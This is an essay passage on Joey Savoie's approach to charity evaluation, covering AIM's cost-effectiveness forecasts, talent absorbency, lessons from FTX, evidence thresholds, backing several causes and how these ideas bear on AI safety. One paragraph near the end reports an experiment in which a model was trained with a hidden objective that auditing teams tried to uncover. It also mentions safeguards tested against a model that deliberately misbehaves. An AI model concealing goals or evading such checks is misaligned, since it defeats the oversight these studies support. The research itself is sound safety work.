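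Another critic read eleven of AIM's analyses and found that staff had estimated the probability of success in three ways, with results from 0.2 to 1.0. One analysis left 30 of 55 suggested values at their defaults. AIM's research director accepted most of the criticism. He said the analyses were forecasts for possible projects, made with very little detail about how the projects would be carried out, and that readers should not treat them as GiveWell-style evaluations. Rough forecasts can help in choosing between ideas, but they are poor evidence that a charity is 60 times as good as GiveWell's best. Savoie tells founders that he prefers a model with five well-sourced inputs to one with 45 inputs, half of which are guesses.

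Savoie (2024) also argued in *Expectations Scale with Scale* that donors should give more weight to costs and expect more from organisations with bigger budgets. He often saw people compare the research output of two organisations without knowing what either spent. In his view, an organisation with 20 staff and $1.5 million should achieve about ten times as much as one with two staff and $150,000. A donor considering a $450,000 proposal should compare it with three new AIM charities, since each started with about $150,000.

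Savoie treated proportional output as a starting point, because founders may be better than later hires but larger organisations can specialise. Some commenters thought charities usually become less efficient as they grow, because they add managers and take on weaker projects. Another pointed out that a digital service has to build its product before it has many users, and that a policy campaign may achieve nothing for years and then change a law, so one year's results can make a good young charity look bad. Savoie agreed that AIM's charities tend to be more cost-effective in years three to five than in their first two. He added that talented founders can make a young charity look cheaper than it is.

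### Careers that can absorb more people

At the EA Global conference in London in 2024, Savoie applied similar reasoning to careers. He suggested multiplying the good one person does in a career by its talent absorbency, the number of capable people it can put to good use before extra people add little. He counted only people who could realistically get in, so the existence of about 125 presidents does not make president a useful career to recommend.

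Founding a charity does rather badly by this measure. AIM launched about 13 charities in 2024, enough for 26 founders working in pairs. Charity Entrepreneurship's *About CE* equates founding a charity with donating about $200,000 a year, which for 26 people comes to $5.2 million. Savoie compared this with founding to give, which means starting an ordinary company to donate the proceeds. He supposed that there was room for 500 people, each doing $50,000 of good. That comes to $25 million, nearly five times the total for charity founders, although each person does a quarter as much good.

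He also argued that the last step into a career matters most. Someone who is 95% of the way to being a good charity founder does only a small part of the good a founder does, so a little help at that point can have a large effect. He thought effective altruism had invested too much in first steps, such as university groups, by comparison. AIM had therefore started training grantmakers, researchers and company founders, who pledge half of anything they earn above $1 million.

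Savoie was less keen on building general skills, for example through a PhD, and advised people to choose a destination and try out the work. The host objected that many successful people had meandering careers. Savoie replied that most people meander, so many successful people will have too, even if planning works better.

His argument could also favour an incubator for AI safety. Yanni (2023), in *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?*, thought there was perhaps one job in the field for every hundred talented people who wanted to work in it. If so, they are stuck at the last step, getting a job, and new organisations would create jobs for them.

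Savoie replied that his organisation did not expect to work on AI however much money was available, and that donors had offered many times to fund it. He said other groups had tried and that it would be worth asking why they had produced so little. Neither he nor any of his staff ranked AI as their top cause, for reasons close to "epistemic scepticism", or doubt about what the evidence can support. A commenter pointed out that a cause can be important without being the top one and asked whether he thought AI safety was important, but Savoie did not answer.

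The argument resumed when AIM began training company founders. In *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator*, Yanni complained that AIM had entered a crowded field while AI safety still lacked organisations. One commenter replied that AIM's staff and donors had chosen near-term causes. Another doubted that money was the obstacle, since Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had raised more than $20 million in roughly its first two years. A third had heard that the field was short of research managers. If so, new organisations would compete with existing ones for the same managers, and training more managers would help more than starting more organisations.

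Which path is better depends on how much good each person does, as well as on absorbency. A career with a tenth as many places does as much good in total if each person in it does ten times as much. The case for AI safety careers depends on each person doing a very large amount of good, because preventing a catastrophe could help everyone alive and all future generations. Charity founders can usually measure their results sooner, but founding also has far more applicants than places.

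Savoie's framework does not exclude AI. In his talk he praised Horizon, which places people in AI policy jobs, and said there was a gap for someone to found AI companies in order to donate. His incubator had also launched Training for Good, which later ran two AI-related fellowships.

### From founders to funders

Savoie had meanwhile become more interested in training donors. He told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that he wanted something like an incubator for foundations, so that 25 funders would each make an informed decision instead of all leaving it to one person. He thought this would avoid the heavy dependence on a few donors that had hurt the movement when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

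In a funding circle, donors look for projects together while keeping their own values and views of the evidence. By 2025 there were circles for global health, mental health, animals and meta charities, and all four sought proposals on the forum, where Savoie posts as Joey. AIM also scheduled a mid-2026 round for new charities that would improve philanthropy, and Savoie expected it to find about six good ideas. He had noticed that wealthy donors responded better to someone who could discuss 50 charities than to someone asking for money for one.

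In March 2025 Savoie announced that he would hand over AIM. He and the board considered more than 100 applicants and chose Kagel, who had run the incubator for the previous year and a half. She became chief executive on 1 December 2025, and he stayed on as a trustee.

Savoie presented his next organisation, Elevate Philanthropy, in *My Career Plan* in January 2026. It takes on projects of 30 to 300 hours that can help several funders at once, such as designing an evaluation system for one foundation and publishing the methods for others to use. He estimated that each of the first projects would do more good than he could expect to do, at best, by founding a company. A commenter asked how he had made this estimate and whether he had converted the benefits into equivalent donations to GiveWell's top charities. Savoie's book about philanthropy, *Twice As Good*, came out in February. Elevate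 published its first public report, on a system for evaluating philanthropic funds, in March.

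## Weak evidence, FTX and the case for several causes, 2022 to 2026

Savoie wanted more independent funders partly because of what had happened to effective altruism's money in 2022. By early that year, Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Sam Bankman-Fried had each pledged billions of dollars. Moskovitz and Tuna are the couple behind Coefficient Giving, and Bankman-Fried had made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Local groups began paying for weekly restaurant dinners, flights to conferences and student retreats. Some members thought this looked wasteful and self-serving. They also worried that the money would distort people's judgement, because a student who could get a salary and free travel by running a longtermist group had little reason to question longtermism. Some organisers were not convinced of longtermism but went along with it because of the money.

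Others thought frugality had been the bigger mistake, because groups had wasted hours to save small sums and low pay had put off capable people who wanted an ordinary middle-class life. Savoie, who had once lived on the world's average income, still leaned towards frugality.

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. He and several colleagues had misused customers' deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

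### What Savoie took from FTX

In his April 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, Savoie put much of the blame on missing feedback, because people who don't soon find out whether their work is succeeding don't catch mistakes early, and the mistakes build up until something crashes. He thought work on poverty and animals was less likely to end this way, because its results are easier to measure and the people who do it tend to be more frugal and conventional.

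He also thought the movement relied on too few funders and deferred to too few thinkers. In his view, many members were bright enough to have been leaders if they had joined ten years earlier, yet they picked a prominent figure and adopted that person's conclusions. Savoie admitted that he benefited from this because some of them deferred to him.

FTX's collapse is strong evidence that depending on one large funder is risky, because charities that had counted on Bankman-Fried's money lost it all at once. It is weaker evidence about the dangers of poor feedback. As a financial company, FTX got plenty of feedback from customers, prices and daily profits and losses, but the people in charge hid the bad news. That was a failure of governance, which Savoie also wanted the movement to improve, and it shows little about whether research on the far future goes wrong more often than work on malaria.

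Frugal norms would have helped only if someone had checked that people followed them. Posting as Joey, Savoie later asked how an 80,000 Hours podcast had come to present Bankman-Fried as frugal. He asked whether Bankman-Fried was not spending much at the time, whether 80,000 Hours did not know about his spending, or whether it knew and presented him that way anyway. In *William MacAskill's Shortform*, MacAskill wrote that he had known nothing of the misuse of deposits and wished he had trusted Bankman-Fried far less. He also wrote that he would no longer assume someone had integrity because they were vegan or had credible plans to give away a fortune.

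Savoie did not want the movement to become afraid of starting new projects. A failed charity loses some money and two founders' time, which is a very different risk from doing serious harm to other people. He thought an organisation should hire an accounting firm, but hiring a second firm to check the first would slow everyone down for little benefit.

Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, brought up a bet that an interviewer had put to Bankman-Fried, with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried had said he would take it. The bet has a slightly higher expected value than declining, at 1.02 worlds (0.51 × 2) compared with one. But someone who takes it ten times has only about a 1 in 840 chance of having any world left, even though the expected value rises to 1.22 worlds.

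Savoie thought anyone tempted by such a bet should check how it looks from other moral views. He used the idea of a moral parliament, in which each plausible ethical theory gets seats according to how likely you think it is to be right. Representatives of a theory with few seats can still win the votes that matter most to them by conceding others. Those of most theories would strongly oppose gambling with everyone's lives, so the bet would fail even if utilitarians held a majority.

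### A minimum of evidence

Longtermism also depends on multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes. When Greenberg went through the basic argument, Savoie agreed that people in the far future matter but doubted the evidence that anyone can help them. He wanted to know what specific outcome a project would bring about, how confident anyone could be of affecting it, and how earlier attempts to shape the future had turned out. He added that many of the assumptions do not hold, but he did not say which, so that part of his case is hard to assess.

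Savoie calls expected value "one tool of many". He also uses expert views and a scoring system that adds several factors instead of multiplying them, so that one enormous number cannot dominate the score. He looks for options that do well on at least 80% of his tools. If he uses three tools, an option must do well on all three, because two out of three is only 67%.

Savoie has also pointed to known flaws in expected value itself. One is the St Petersburg paradox, which involves a game that pays $2 if a coin lands heads on the first toss, $4 if the first heads comes on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. Another is the optimiser's curse, which means that the highest of many rough estimates is usually too high. This also affects AIM's choice of ideas. He raised these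 points while defending Animal Charity Evaluators, which combines cost-effectiveness estimates with other methods. He thought ten hours spent on a cost-effectiveness model alone would probably give a less accurate answer than combining methods. He still finds such models very useful, and thinks most of the world uses them too little.

Under Savoie's strictest rule, which he described to Greenberg, a claim has to meet a minimum standard of evidence before he counts it at all, however large the expected value. In his 2025 question session, he put it differently, saying that he would not trade away "true" expected value, but that people in practice only have models of it. He was comfortable with risk but discounted uncertain estimates because, as evidence comes in, most effects turn out to be closer to zero than they first looked.

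These rules can give different answers. A threshold gives a weakly supported project no weight, while discounting only reduces its value, so the project can still rank first if enough value is left.

Suppose a donor has $1 million. Mosquito nets would save about 180 people at GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life. The estimate for a speculative project is 10,000 people saved. Each estimate has a typical error, E. The donor's prior, or belief before seeing the estimate, is that the true effects of such projects centre on zero, with a typical spread of P. If the errors and the true effects both follow bell curves, the best guess of a project's true effect is the estimate multiplied by P² / (P² + E²).

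| | Estimated lives saved | Typical error | Best guess if P is 100 | Best guess if P is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 180 | 50 | 144 | 180 |
| Speculative project | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 385 |

Nets are 36 times as good as the speculative project with the narrower prior, but only half as good with the wider one. The reversal comes entirely from the prior, since the donor has learned nothing new about either project. The results of earlier health charities can help to set the prior for a new one, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to prevent human extinction. A narrow prior also comes close to assuming that no project could be thousands of times better than nets, which longtermists dispute.

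Discounting does prevent a fundraiser from making a project look better simply by imagining a bigger payoff. If the claim for the speculative project doubles to 20,000 lives and its error doubles too, the best guess under the narrow prior falls from four lives to two.

A threshold blocks the same argument without requiring people to agree on a prior, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Suppose a project must have at least a 50% chance of working. A project with a 49% chance of saving 10,000 lives then counts as zero, which ranks it below one with a 51% chance of saving 100 lives, which counts as 51. If one more study raises the first project's chance to 51%, its value jumps from zero to 5,100 lives. Savoie has not said what his own cut-off is. A threshold is a quick way to turn down weak proposals, but discounting is easier to defend when the stakes are high, because people have to state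 the assumption they disagree about.

### Backing about five causes

Savoie's distrust of any single method also leads him to support more than one cause. In *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*, Savoie (2024) argued that most charities prioritise far too little and that effective altruism often prioritises too much. He would prefer a list of about five top causes. He admitted that five is fairly arbitrary, but thought it better than one cause or no limit.

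His first reason is that he doubts anyone can compare the best causes well. It is easy to tell a mountain from a hill at a distance, but hard to tell which of two mountains is taller. Choosing between two malaria charities is fairly simple, and so is ruling out donkey sanctuaries. Health and income are harder to compare. GiveWell surveys donors, staff and recipients to decide how much weight to give each, and an evaluator that gave income four times as much weight could reasonably recommend different charities. Comparing shrimp welfare with mosquito nets requires judging which animals are sentient, how much their suffering matters and how much evidence to demand. Someone could spend a lifetime on any of these questions without becoming confident in the answer.

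He also thinks returns fall quickly within a cause. He suspects that if AIM launched more than three to five charities a year in one area, they would compete for founders, money and mentors. He told Clearer Thinking that talent runs out before ideas do. Returns fall for donors too. If a foundation puts $100 million into mental health, the first $10 million will do much more good per dollar than the rest.

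There may also be causes that nobody has found. Effective altruists came to their current causes largely through historical accident, and they have never reviewed every problem that destroys more than ten million years of healthy life a year. People who have spent years on one cause rarely abandon it for another, but a movement that already supports several can more easily add one. Savoie sees effective altruism as a question, which in practice requires a movement that can take on new causes.

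Savoie allowed that concentrating on one cause could still be right if it were thousands of times better than the others, because its tenth new charity might then do more good than the best new charity anywhere else. He called the claim that any cause is that much better bold and unsupported. But if returns fall gradually, a much smaller difference would be enough. Suppose each new charity in a cause does 20% less good than the one before. The tenth then does about 13% as much good as the first, so in a cause eight times as good as any other, even the tenth charity would do more good than the first charity elsewhere. If each does half as much good as the one before, the cause would have to be more than 500 times as good.

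One commenter did claim a difference of that size, estimating that campaigns against caging hens were 462 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and the Shrimp Welfare Project 64,300 times. The figure for hens depends heavily on how much welfare a chicken is capable of, and it falls to 2.4 if neuron count determines that capacity. He thought that few people, on reflection, would trust neuron counts enough to prefer the charities that help humans.

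These numbers support Savoie's point that such comparisons are fragile, but they do not show that the causes are about equally good. If 2.4 and 462 are equally likely to be right, the average is 232, and a donor who follows expected value would still give to help the hens. Savoie needs his discounting or his threshold to avoid that conclusion, so his case for several causes depends partly on his view of evidence.

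Another commenter thought that people underrate specialising, because the returns to being at the frontier of a field are very high and two half-time jobs in different causes are unlikely to do more good than one full-time job. The commenter applied the same argument to donations, since people who work in a field are better at spotting good opportunities there. Savoie agrees about organisations and has some sympathy with the argument for individuals. He wants each charity to focus entirely on its own cause, and mainly asks incubators, large funders and the movement as a whole to diversify.

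A harder objection came from a commenter who had compared therapy with mosquito nets and struggled to make therapy look better where malaria is common. He worried about people combining "plausible" assumptions that they would not defend as their best guesses. If a case needs five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. Savoie makes a similar complaint about longtermism, and it also applies to a top-five list unless someone argues for each cause on it. The commenter was still happy to support farmed animals, global health and catastrophic risks together, because he felt very uncertain about how they compare.

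### How far this reaches AI

None of these arguments is about AI in particular, but AI has become the hardest test for them. After attending EA Global in 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from poor people and animals. In April 2026 he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had plainly been wrong. He now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds a lot of AI safety work, but the facts he cites do not depend on his employer.

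Matthews had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. He had also distrusted any argument that took a lot of imagination. In 2015, Savoie's methods would probably have led Savoie to the same mistake. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far the current approach to AI would go, so consulting experts would have counted against AI as a cause, and there was little direct evidence to meet a threshold for evidence.

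AI was also a counterexample to Savoie's expectation that uncertain effects shrink as evidence comes in. In 2024 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made forecasts that many people thought were wild, including $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote, investment for that year was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. One success does not refute a general tendency, and Matthews mentions an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, whose predictions went badly wrong. But this success was very large, and a donor who ignored weak evidence would have missed it.

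When Matthews's post *The AI people have been right a lot* appeared on the effective altruism forum, the main dispute was whether the people who had been right about AI had also made it safer. A sceptic argued that AI companies would have done much of the safety work anyway, because customers want reliable products. Others answered that effective altruists had helped to build institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes, often for low pay. The existence of these organisations does not show whether they reduced the risk, which was the sceptic's question.

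Some AI safety work now produces quick feedback. In one experiment that the commenters discussed, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a dish, which is easy and may not work in a patient. The comparison is fair, but the researchers knew the right answer and could find out within days whether a method worked. Redwood Research can similarly test whether its safeguards catch a model that deliberately misbehaves.

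Nobody can yet measure whether such methods will work on much more capable systems, or whether any of them has prevented a catastrophe. As one commenter said, AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody can have prevented one. It is even uncertain whether the overall effect has been good or bad. Another commenter suggested that people worried about AI had interested some future leaders of AI companies in the technology and helped OpenAI get started, which may have started the race between companies earlier. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj likewise argued that the early warnings may have done harm.

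Many people worry about AI for the sake of those already alive, so rejecting longtermism is not enough to dismiss AI risk. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. Saving that many people with mosquito nets, at $5,500 per life, would cost $44 million, so any project that achieved the same reduction in risk for less would be more cost-effective. But the one in a million is still a guess. Savoie does not doubt that future people matter, and counting only the living does not address his objection that the evidence is weak.

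A high enough risk of extinction would also lower the value of other causes. One commenter pointed out that malaria nets look much worse if everyone is about to die, because their estimated benefits depend on the children they save living full lives. A 10% chance that everyone dies soon would cut the value of nets by roughly a tenth and change few decisions, while a 90% chance would change most of them.

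MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, accepted that AI should be a major focus but, like Savoie, wanted a longer list of causes. He would keep global health, farmed animals, AI safety and biosecurity, and add others such as AI welfare, AI-enabled coups and space governance. He described AI as a set of predictions that matters for almost every cause. Someone working on global poverty, for example, could study how to make sure poor people benefit from AI. He did not want the movement to focus entirely on AI, because there is a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years. He would review his own focus after about five years.

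MacAskill shares Savoie's premise that effective altruists should change their minds when the evidence changes, and he worried that some people who talk about principles are really protecting the old causes. But about half of the 16 areas on MacAskill's list are explicitly about AI, so many of them would become less urgent at the same time if AI progress stalled. Savoie's list would protect a donor better against that, because its causes depend on different assumptions. However, Savoie's preference for measurable results would rule out most of the new areas at the stage when a few extra people might make the biggest difference.

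In a comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one member argued that the movement, with only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, was too small to hedge and could reasonably concentrate on AI, which hardly anyone else was working on effectively. That argument has weakened as the money has grown. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Donors with that much can afford to support many causes. But most of it depends on the value of two AI companies, so the movement could again rely on a few funders, as it did before FTX collapsed.

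In *Everything is neglected* (January 2026), Savoie returned to how to choose between causes. He argued that calling a cause neglected means little, because almost every cause gets less than it needs and less than some better-funded one. He said donors should instead compare the options they are choosing between, as specifically as they can. He also suggested they look at who is on the edge of their moral circle, meaning the last group they would still care about, which for him was shrimp.

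The post does not discuss AI, but a commenter noted that climate change has had far more attention than AI safety, though he was not sure that it had received a larger share of what it needs. MacAskill's claim that AI-enabled coups are more neglected than technical AI safety is the kind of specific comparison Savoie asked for. Savoie's test could favour longtermism, since future people are on the edge of many donors' moral circles and he agrees that they matter. But he added that donors should also consider the evidence, how solvable a problem is and what results cost, which were his reasons for resisting longtermism in 2023.
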